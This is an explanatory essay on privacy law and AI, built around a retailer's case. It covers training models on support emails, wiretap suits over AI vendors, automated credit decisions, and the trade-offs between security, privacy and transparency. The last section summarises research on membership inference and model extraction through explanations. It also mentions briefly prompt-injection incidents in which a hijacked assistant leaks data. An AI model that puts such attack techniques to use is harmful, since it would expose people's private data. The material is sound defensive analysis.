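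The CCPA requires a notice, at or before collection, that lists the categories of personal information, the purposes, how long the business keeps each category or how it decides that, and whether it sells or shares the information. "Sharing" here means disclosure for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. Californians can opt out of sale and sharing, but opting out doesn't stop the retailer from training its own assistant on their emails. They can ask the retailer to delete the emails, subject to exceptions.

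A vendor that acts as the retailer's service provider may use the data to improve what it supplies to the retailer. If the vendor instead gives the retailer a discount in return for chats to train its general models, this could count as a sale, and Californians could then refuse it.

### Training on old support emails

The retailer collected its 100,000 support exchanges to answer customers and now wants to fine-tune a model on them. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it for incompatible ones. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, the context, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Training an assistant to answer the same kinds of question is fairly close to the original purpose, but predicting which customers are pregnant is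 not.

The EDPB expects a company's stated purpose to describe what kind of model it is developing, what the model should do, and whether it is for internal use or for sale. "Developing AI" is too vague. The retailer must also tell customers about the new purpose before it starts using their data for that purpose.

The retailer then needs a legal basis, and most companies in this position choose legitimate interest. To rely on it, the retailer must pass all three steps of the EDPB's test.

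A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly described and real at the time. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, so the retailer easily meets this requirement.

**Is the processing necessary?** Training on personal data is necessary only if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. The retailer could test this by, for example, fine-tuning one adapter on all the raw emails and another on 10,000 exchanges with invented names and numbers. If staff can't tell the answers apart, the retailer has shown that it doesn't need the raw emails. That test itself uses personal data, so it would be safer to start with the smaller set and add more only if the answers are poor.

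**Do customers' interests outweigh the retailer's?** This depends on the nature of the data, the possible consequences and what customers could reasonably expect. Marta's direct relationship with the retailer helps its case, but she wrote to get a refund, and her email changes the service for every customer. The EDPB adds that mentioning training in the privacy policy isn't enough to make people reasonably expect it. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing and its effect on users.

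If the balance seems to go against the retailer, it can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests a delay between collecting data and training on it, an unconditional opt-out, and erasure even where the law doesn't require it. But measures the law already requires don't count at this step. For example, the duty to minimise data already covers removing phone numbers the model doesn't need, so removing them may not count as an additional safeguard.

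The retailer would normally need explicit consent to use emails in which customers describe burns, because information about health is a special category under Article 9 of the GDPR. Legitimate interest isn't enough. In the Meta case the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set. The retailer should therefore filter out reports of injuries before it does anything else.

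The retailer would probably pass if it removed information about injuries, replaced real details with invented ones, emailed customers a month in advance and gave them a working opt-out. It would probably fail if it trained on the raw emails and announced this only in its privacy policy. Letting the vendor use the emails for its general model would be even harder to defend, because the customers have no relationship with the vendor and the retailer doesn't need the vendor's other products to improve.

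A German ruling gives companies some support. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. In its preliminary assessment, the court accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis, partly because users could object. A company would have a weaker case for training on Marta's refund email, because she never published it.

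### Consent and opt-outs

A company that relies on legitimate interest must respect the right to object. Article 21 requires Marta to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the retailer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The opt-out that the EDPB suggests would not require reasons. If 5% of customers opted out, the retailer would still have about 95,000 exchanges, so refusing to offer the opt-out is hard to justify.

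The timing of an objection matters more than the form. If Marta objects before training, her email stays out of the model, but if she objects afterwards, her objection can't take full effect until the retailer next retrains its adapter.

Consent gives Marta more control because silence means no. It must be specific and freely given, and she can withdraw it at any time. The retailer can't make her refund depend on it, since processing the refund doesn't require training. A pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. Few customers may bother to say yes, and those who do may not resemble the rest. But the retailer only needs examples of typical questions, so a modest number of willing customers could be enough.

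American law relies less on consent, except when a company breaks an earlier promise. Suppose the retailer's website said in 2023, "We use your messages only to answer you," and the retailer now deletes that sentence and trains on the old messages. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to loosen their data practices through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented the information to marketers.

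The warning isn't binding, but the principle behind it is two decades old. The retailer can apply new terms to new messages if it announces them clearly. It should ask for consent before applying them to old messages, or leave those messages out.

### Wiretap suits over AI vendors

Californians have used a much older law against companies whose AI vendors process customer calls and chats. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, prohibits anyone from reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. It also prohibits helping someone else do so. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is higher. A claim over 10,000 chats could reach $50 million without proof of any loss, which is why lawyers bring these cases.

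A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so the retailer doesn't violate section 631 by reading what Marta writes to it. The dispute is over the vendor. If the vendor's software is just the retailer's tool, like a tape recorder, the conversation has only two parties. If the vendor is a third party, it needs Marta's consent, and the retailer may be liable for letting it listen without that consent.

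In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California treated a vendor that recorded visitors' activity on a company's website as that company's tool, because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the vendor used the data for its own purposes. Other judges ask whether the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), the court applied the capability test to AI. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies including Verizon and Hulu, where Google's software transcribed calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool and couldn't use the calls to train its models without its clients' permission. The court let the case continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls this way. Later in 2025, another judge in the same district largely allowed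 a similar claim in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, where an AI system had answered a customer's call to order a pizza. The vendor's privacy policy described using data to improve its products.

These rulings decided only that the claims could go forward. Plaintiffs may do worse once they must produce evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for a shoe company whose website chat ran on Salesforce's software, because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read messages in transit. The decision was unpublished, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open which of the two tests applies.

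The capability test seems too broad as a final standard. Almost any company that hosts data could read some of it, so the test would also treat ordinary telephone and email suppliers as eavesdroppers. But it makes practical sense early in a case, when a caller can't see the vendor's contract or its training data. A judge who demanded proof of actual use at that stage would dismiss many valid claims along with the weak ones.

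A contract that forbids the vendor to train on chats helps the retailer under the test in *Noom* but may not under the one in *Ambriz*. Consent protects the retailer under both tests. Before Marta types anything, the chat window can tell her that an outside company's AI will process and record the conversation, and ask her to continue only if she agrees. The notice that satisfies Article 50 wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't mention the vendor.

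### Whether notices inform anyone

Most people don't read privacy policies. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. Almost all missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. The students had little at stake, but customers in a hurry for a refund are unlikely to be more careful.

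Reading the policy may not help much either. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., Stanford, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use consumers' chats for training by default, and some appeared to keep them indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, so even a careful reader could be left guessing. The study covers consumer chatbots, whose terms usually differ from those for business customers, so it doesn't establish what the retailer's vendor does with Marta's emails.

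A short notice in the conversation itself works differently. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced staff did, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. People had clearly understood the notice and acted on it. It is less clear that they made better decisions, since the same bot was an effective seller when they didn't know what it was. The drop in sales also gives companies a strong reason to hide the notice, so a voluntary rule would probably fail.

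Other labels have less effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, some labelled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but it didn't significantly change how much the arguments persuaded them. A label can therefore inform people without changing what they think. This isn't necessarily a failure, because an argument may be good whoever wrote it.

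Long privacy notices can be useful even if customers like Marta don't read them. King and her colleagues could compare six companies only because the companies had to publish their policies. Regulators and journalists also read these notices, as do businesses deciding whether to trust a vendor with their customers' data. The FTC can compare a company's written statement with its conduct, and in *Taylor* such a statement helped a customer's lawsuit survive. Writing the notice also requires someone at the retailer to find out where the emails go, and that person may discover that a vendor has been keeping them for years.

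None of this justifies putting a choice only in a privacy policy that few people read. The retailer can keep the full policy for those who need it, put the AI notice at the top of the chat, and ask about training in a separate message with a button for refusing. It can also count how many customers refuse, and so learn something about their expectations that it couldn't learn from a privacy policy.

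## Automated decisions about consumers

Some companies use AI to make decisions about consumers as well as to answer their questions. Suppose the retailer also lends money for larger purchases, and Marta Lindqvist applies to borrow 2,000 euros for a new kitchen. A scoring company's model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay. A clerk at the retailer reviews the score, the application and three months of bank statements, then accepts or refuses the application. The clerk refused 985 of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below 50. Marta scores 41, and the clerk refuses her application.

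A consumer's rights depend largely on whether an AI model or an employee made the decision about them. European, Californian and Colorado law each use a different test to determine this.

### Three definitions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would allow the contract exception even where a human could have made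 the decision, but it isn't law.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two American regimes. California defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as software that processes personal information and substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. The rules apply only to businesses large enough to fall under the CCPA, and those businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

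Colorado's definition is broader. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output a company uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act also covers insurance and essential government services, and has no minimum company size. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the Act replaces a stricter 2024 law and drops its requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reasonable care.

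Most of the retailer's AI falls outside both state laws, because neither law lists kettle purchases or refunds among the subjects it covers, and Colorado expressly excludes fraud prevention and customer service triage. Article 22 has no such list. A fraud filter that delays Marta's kettle by a day probably doesn't affect her significantly. An assistant that refuses her a refund she is legally entitled to arguably has a legal effect on her, even if the refund is only 40 euros.

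### When a score is itself the decision

A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

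The Court of Justice was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. The bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which could, would owe no explanation if only the bank were treated as making the decision. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

A lender that refuses 98.5% of low scorers very probably draws strongly on the score, so the scoring company needs one of the three exceptions. It can't easily rely on a contract, because Marta's contract would be with the retailer, so it may need her explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that court to decide. The Court of Justice gave no percentage for "strongly", and a lender that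 refused 70% of low scorers after reading their bank statements would be a much harder case.

If the retailer ran the model itself, one company would both calculate the score and decide, so the gap wouldn't arise. The issue would then be whether the clerk really decides. European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 do not count a token gesture as human involvement, and require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their role was more than symbolic.

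### What an explanation has to contain

If Article 22 applies, Marta can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient.

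The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

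Suppose each late payment on record lowers a score by 5 points, and Marta has two. Without them she would have scored 51 and passed the threshold of 50. With that explanation, she knows what to dispute if both late payments are errors. If only one is, she knows that correcting it would raise her score to 46, still below the threshold. In most modern models the effect of one fact depends on the others, so an average effect could mislead her, and the company would have to rerun the model with her own data changed.

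The agency also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. In Colorado, by contrast, a company may withhold a trade secret on its own judgment if it tells the consumer that it has done so.

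### One refusal under three laws

The table shows how each law would apply to Marta's loan if she lived where that law is in force and the decision came after 1 January 2027. After the first row, the California entries apply if the state's rules cover the loan.

| | European Union | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law apply? | Yes to the score, and to the refusal if the clerk's review is a formality | Probably not to a household loan; to other loans only if the clerk fails the test of human involvement | Probably, unless the retailer shows that the clerk judged independently |
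| Notice before | That the decision is automated, its logic and the likely consequences | How the system works, her rights, and how the retailer decides if she opts out | A prominent public notice that the retailer uses such a system |
| Notice after | An explanation if she asks | An explanation of the output and its use if she asks | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role and her rights |
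| Can she opt out? | She doesn't need to, because the law bans the decision unless an exception applies | Yes, unless the retailer offers a human appeal instead | No |
| Can she correct data? | Yes | Yes, under the CCPA's general right | Yes, but only facts, not scores or predictions |
| Can a person review it? | Yes, if the exception is a contract or consent | Yes, if the retailer chose to offer an appeal | Yes, as far as is commercially reasonable |

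California's rules cover lending decisions, but the CCPA exempts personal information that lenders collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers loans for personal or household purposes. The state's ADMT rules therefore probably wouldn't apply to Marta's kitchen loan, even if nobody looked at her file. They could protect a self-employed baker who borrows to buy an oven for work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's Act applies to various kinds of data that California exempts. In both states, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles Marta to the main reasons for a refusal.

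The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published on 11 August, would let a lender combine the two notices, so the retailer could add the state's information to its federal letter. That information includes how to find out the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data. If Marta asked for the data used in the decision, the retailer would also have to give her the score.

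The Act doesn't let her correct her score of 41, but she can correct the late-payment records used to calculate it. The draft would then require the retailer to make the decision again with the right data. The limit on correcting scores therefore matters less when the data is wrong than when the data is right but the model weighs it badly.

The Act requires human review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, considers the relevant evidence, and doesn't default to the system's output. The draft adds that the reviewer should normally be someone other than the original decision-maker, may not use automated decision-making technology in the review, and must answer within 45 days.

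One of its examples allows a less demanding review. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. Once the reviewer finds that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was below the threshold, the reviewer may stop without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of review. Such a review would also do little to help Marta, since a model that undervalues her income could be working as intended.

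European consumers may get a simpler route under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives loan applicants an explanation and a human review whenever assessing their credit involves automated processing, so Marta wouldn't have to prove that the clerk's role was a formality.

### Whether the clerk counts as human involvement

California's test of human involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the system's output means and how to use it, to analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and to have the power to decide differently based on that analysis.

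The retailer's clerk could pass the test even if she refuses 985 of 1,000 low scorers, because she has been trained in what a score of 41 means, she opens the bank statements, and her job description lets her approve anyone. She is most likely to fail on the second part, the review of the statements. If she handles 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, which is not long to analyse three months of statements.

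A reviewer can meet all three conditions and still accept a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them knew how to read the suggestion, looked at the images and were free to disagree. Repetition probably makes reviewers less likely to catch errors, as it did for the testers of Anthropic's coding agent, who rejected dangerous commands less and less often as a session went on.

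People don't always defer to automated recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also check the score against the caller's account and official records. A loan clerk can likewise check a score against bank statements if she has time to read them.

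The clerk's record doesn't show which kind of reviewer she is, because even a careful clerk will agree with nearly all of the scores if they are good. But it does limit how many applicants she can have protected from a wrong score. She approved 15 of the 1,000 applicants with low scores. Suppose 5% of those scores were wrong, so that 50 applicants should have got a loan. Even if all 15 approvals were right, the other 35 were wrongly refused.

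The retailer could learn more by giving the reviewer 200 files from low-scoring applicants with the score hidden, so that she decides from the application and the statements alone. If she refuses 197, seeing the score makes almost no difference. If she refuses 140, the score is probably responsible for most of the gap between that 70% and the 98.5% she refuses when she can see it. California's test doesn't require such an experiment. It depends on whether a reviewer is in a position to decide, which a regulator can verify from training records and workloads, but a company can satisfy much of it with paperwork alone.

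### The argument over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules under the Act by 1 January 2027. An interim draft followed the August draft on 6 October, and the rules were still not final at the 26 October hearing. The enacted text does not make the Act's start date conditional on finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

The main dispute is over the meaning of "materially influence". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under Standard 1, an output is too minor to count only if its effect is trifling. Under Standard 2, it is too minor if it isn't a substantial factor, and it may also be too minor if other information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume material influence if a score concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the outcome matches it, all of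 which are true of Marta's refusal.

The company can rebut that presumption under Standard 1 by showing, for example, that the clerk recorded her own judgment before she saw the score. Under Standard 2, it can also do so by showing that someone with the knowledge and authority to decide independently analyzed substantial other information, and that this information supports the outcome. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, predicts that companies will find it easier to argue under Standard 2 that their tools fall outside the Act.

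Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the interim draft adopted Standard 2. The Chamber welcomed that choice but wants the department to remove the matching outcome from the presumption. It argues that including a matching outcome confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software. Companies would then have less reason to pay for human review.

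The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little, as the clerk's record shows. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The retailer can find out how long the clerk spent on Marta's file and what the clerk would have decided without the score, but Marta can't.

Crenshaw also objects to naming every source of data, including a vendor's own suppliers, and would have companies disclose only categories such as "consumer reporting agencies". That would save companies much of the work of tracing sources, but an applicant who doesn't know which firm supplied a false record of a late payment will struggle to get that firm to correct it. Another objection is that disclosing scores could help people work out how a model operates. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious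 and intentional violations" at first, but that promise isn't binding. At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups made similar complaints about timing and conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Consumer groups want stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments on the proposals. They called them a positive step, but warned that companies could use some provisions to escape responsibility. Under Standard 2, for example, a retailer could have its clerk fill in a form stating that she analysed the bank statements, and then argue that the Act doesn't apply. Marta would lose the notice, the correction and the review, because all three depend on material influence. The presumption helps her only if the attorney general checks whether the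 form is true.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act gives consumers no new right to sue. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but this rule expires in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

A lawsuit adds some uncertainty. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued in April over the 2024 law and that enforcement is suspended as a result. The legislature has since replaced that law, and a suspension of the old law wouldn't automatically apply to the new one. Mills's account of the new Act is also unreliable, because it includes impact assessments that aren't in the enacted text. A lender with customers in Colorado should therefore prepare for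 1 January.

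## Where security, privacy and transparency conflict

The explanation that lets Marta Lindqvist challenge her credit score also gives other people information about the scoring model, and possibly about the borrowers whose data was used to train it. Security measures can also put privacy at risk. The logs that help the retailer trace an attack contain private conversations that a thief could copy.

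### Explanations that reveal who was in the training data

Marta learned that without her two late payments she would have scored 51 and passed. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change that would reverse the decision. It also shows how far her record is from the boundary between acceptance and refusal. A model's training records often lie farther from that boundary than new records do. An attacker who has someone's details can therefore submit them, measure the distance and guess whether that person's record was in the training data. With a lender's model, a correct guess could reveal a past loan.

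Shokri and co-authors were the first to demonstrate membership inference from explanations, in a paper released in 2019 and published at a conference in 2021. Their attack used explanations that score each feature's influence on the result. If a model is confident about a record, small changes hardly affect its answer, so the scores vary little, and low variance suggests that the record was in the training data. The attack worked on explanations calculated from a model's gradients. It failed on LIME, which alters the record many times and fits a simple linear model to the answers. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack was 59% to 62% accurate on small photos, compared with 50% for guessing.

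LIME has since turned out to leak too. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) used LIME's linear model to estimate a record's distance from the target model's decision boundary. Their attacker needs about 30 records of known membership to set a cutoff distance, and then one explanation per target. On shopping records with 600 features, the attack was right 85% of the time, and one type of counterfactual raised this to 95%. On census data with 14 features, where the target model was as accurate on new people as on those it had trained on, the attack did no better than guessing.

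A loan model may use only a dozen or so facts, but that alone doesn't make it safe. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a 14-feature model of brainwave recordings. Counterfactual explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, according to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies. The review notes that some attacks succeed without an explanation, so only comparing results with and without one shows how much it adds.

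Oksuz and colleagues also cite a test on home-equity credit data, in which an attack using the distance to the counterfactual identified 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 applicants were in the training data, that attack would correctly flag about 51 of them and wrongly flag about 90 of the other applicants. It therefore poses little risk to most borrowers. However, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even models that generalise well can leak a small subset of their training records.

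An explanation can also expose the person who receives it. If Marta's letter lists "late payments: −10 points" and each late payment deducts 5, anyone who finds the letter can work out that she had two. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct people's data from such explanations, even if the model never trained on that data. Explanations that cite past cases are riskier. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some methods show the training records that most influenced a decision, so an attacker knows for certain that those records were in the training data.

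The retailer can reduce these risks by explaining decisions only to logged-in applicants, storing the letters as carefully as it would bank statements, and never citing another customer's record. The login requirement prevents outsiders from testing thousands of records through an open interface, although a thief could still apply in Marta's name.

Altering the explanations is less suitable for a lender. Ben Hmida and colleagues cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, using methods such as limiting extreme values, removing small ones and adding noise. But they tested image models and measured the reduction against an unusually strong attack, the best of 20 runs. With the usual set-up, the attack identified at most 0.52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Marta is also entitled to know how the lender actually treated her data. If noise turned her corrected score of 46 into 51, she would wrongly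 believe that fixing one late payment was enough.

Differentially private training avoids that problem, because an explanation computed only from a model trained this way can't weaken the privacy guarantee for its training records. The guarantee doesn't cover what the letter reveals about Marta, however, and this kind of training usually makes the model less accurate.

### Training against altered inputs

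Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an input, but the model learns this only from its training data. Its answers therefore become more stable around training records than around new ones, and an attacker can measure the difference. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) altered photos to mislead a model and checked how confident it remained in the right answer. High confidence suggested that the photo was in the training data.

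They tested six defences, all of which made membership inference easier. Across three datasets, the attacker's advantage over guessing was 2 to 4.5 times as large as it was for ordinary models. The table compares ordinary training with two of the defences. The membership figures are for the better of two attacks, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy on altered photos | CIFAR-10: membership attack | Faces: accuracy on altered photos | Faces: membership attack |
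|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 57.43% | 2.92% | 55.85% |
| Projected gradient descent | 46.61% | 75.67% | 77.63% | 68.83% |
| Difference-based | 46.50% | 67.08% | 83.85% | 65.59% |

The difference-based method trains on the original photo and penalises the gap between the model's outputs for the original and altered versions. On CIFAR-10 it was about as robust as training with projected gradient descent but leaked much less, and on faces it was more robust and leaked less. Some of the privacy loss therefore came from the choice of method and wasn't necessary for robustness. Song and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest attack accuracy, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

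*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) supports a related trade-off. It found that recent defences against model inversion work because the protected models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. This makes the models easier to fool. Because the study is about inversion, it doesn't confirm the 2019 membership figures, which are best read as evidence of a mechanism and not as an estimate for current models.

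This conflict matters most to the retailer if it verifies customers' identities from photos, because people attack such checks and face images are sensitive. Its developers can compare several training methods for both robustness and leakage, and leave confidence scores out of the model's answers. The fraud filter may not need adversarial training if the retailer adds independent checks on orders.

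### How long to keep the logs

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a purpose and keep that data only as long as necessary, but security staff often don't know in advance what they will need. EchoLeak became public about five months after researchers found it, and SalesBleed about three months after Zenity reported it. A company that first learned of either flaw when it became public would have needed records from at least that far back to check whether anyone had exploited it.

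Those records don't have to include every conversation. To find out whose data leaked, an investigator needs to know which records the assistant opened and where it sent its messages. The full text of conversations is mainly useful for working out how an attack succeeded. Software can also scan each message for hidden instructions as it arrives and store only the alerts. The retailer could therefore keep four kinds of record for different periods.

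| Record | Contents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Emails, prompts and replies, without card numbers or passwords | 30 days |
| Activity log | Times, customer codes, the numbers of the documents and orders opened, tool calls, destinations and model version, but no message text | 180 days |
| Case file | Exchanges connected with a suspected attack | Until the case closes, with a review every three months |
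| Security tests | Staged attacks on invented customers, with the results | Several years |

The law doesn't set these retention periods, and a company that is slow to detect attacks might need longer ones. At 400 emails a day, a thief who copied the stored conversations would get 12,000 emails, compared with 146,000 if the retailer kept them for a year. The security tests contain no customer data, and they are the retailer's best evidence if a court asks whether its protection was appropriate.

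The assistant should be able to add to the activity log but not read or delete it, so that a hijacked model can't leak the log or hide what it did. The retailer should also ban using the logs to train models or rate employees. The same retention periods have to apply to backups and vendors' copies, or they will achieve little. The support mailbox needs its own retention limit because it holds the original emails.

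If Marta asks for erasure, the retailer can delete her conversations immediately unless they belong to an open case. It's harder to decide what to do with the activity log, which identifies her only by a code that a separate list links to her name. If the retailer deletes that link and later discovers that someone copied her order history in June, it can't warn her. The right to erasure mainly covers data that a company no longer needs, so the retailer has a good argument for keeping the link until the 180 days end, solely for breach notices, but it should tell her that it's keeping it.

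The scheme carries some risk because, if the retailer discovers an attack after 60 days, it will know which orders the assistant opened but may no longer have the text that misled the assistant.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The access limits on the retailer's assistant meet that standard, because the retailer could announce that the database tool returns only one customer's orders without giving an attacker anything useful.

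A fraud filter can't stay fully secure once its workings are public, because it has no separate key that the retailer could replace after a leak. A thief who knows its weights and threshold can calculate how to alter an order to get past it. Google's publication of Magika likewise let researchers compute their attack on Gmail exactly. Secrecy helps protect such a filter, but less so over time, because each decision reveals something about how the filter works.

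Attackers can copy a model with fewer queries when it explains its answers. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, researchers needed 10 gradient explanations to copy an image model with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the model's answers. In another, researchers used counterfactual explanations to copy a model of census data, and after 1,000 queries the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Limiting queries per account slows attackers, but they can open more accounts.

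Explaining a model's decisions does more harm when people can fake what the model measures. A borrower who learns that late payments lower her score can start paying on time, which makes her a better risk. A fraud filter's operator can't explain as much as a lender can, because a thief who learns that express delivery to a new address raises his fraud score will choose ordinary post.

When the filter holds an honest customer's order, the retailer can tell her that the address is new and ask her to confirm the order through the phone number already on her account. A thief who has only her card details can read the same message but can't complete the check.

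The law makes some of the same distinctions. Colorado's rules on automated decisions cover lending but not fraud prevention. Colorado also lets a company decide for itself whether to keep a trade secret out of an explanation, while in the EU a regulator or court decides. The EU procedure is slower but better, because someone outside the company can check whether the secret protects the system or only hides a rule the company would be embarrassed to defend.

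Secrecy about a security flaw should end once the flaw is fixed. Aim Security and Zenity both waited for repairs before they published. The delay avoided alerting attackers to flaws they could still exploit, and the published reports still gave affected companies a reason to search their logs.

### Which conflicts good design can remove

A conflict is inherent if the same fact helps both the person entitled to it and an attacker. A truthful counterfactual must reveal part of the decision boundary near Marta's record, and the link that lets the retailer warn her about a breach also identifies her to anyone who steals it. Design can limit who gets such facts and how often, but it can't make them harmless.

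Poor design creates many of the other conflicts. A company may store whole conversations for years because nobody changed the logging software's default setting, or refuse to describe its assistant because the assistant can open every customer's record. In those cases, the company can improve privacy or transparency without giving up security.

It is less clear whether adversarial training forces a trade-off between security and privacy. The 2019 results show that some methods are better than others for both robustness and privacy, and they don't prove that a robust model must expose its training data. But the privacy risk will persist as long as models are more stable around their training records than around new ones.

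### Data that the retailer never collects

If the retailer never asks for a customer's date of birth, a hijacked assistant can't reveal it, a model can't memorise it, and nobody has to protect it in the logs or explain how it affected a loan. Leaving systems unconnected has similar benefits. A vendor without an access token can't lose one, and the redesigned assistant can't leak old support tickets because its search no longer includes them.

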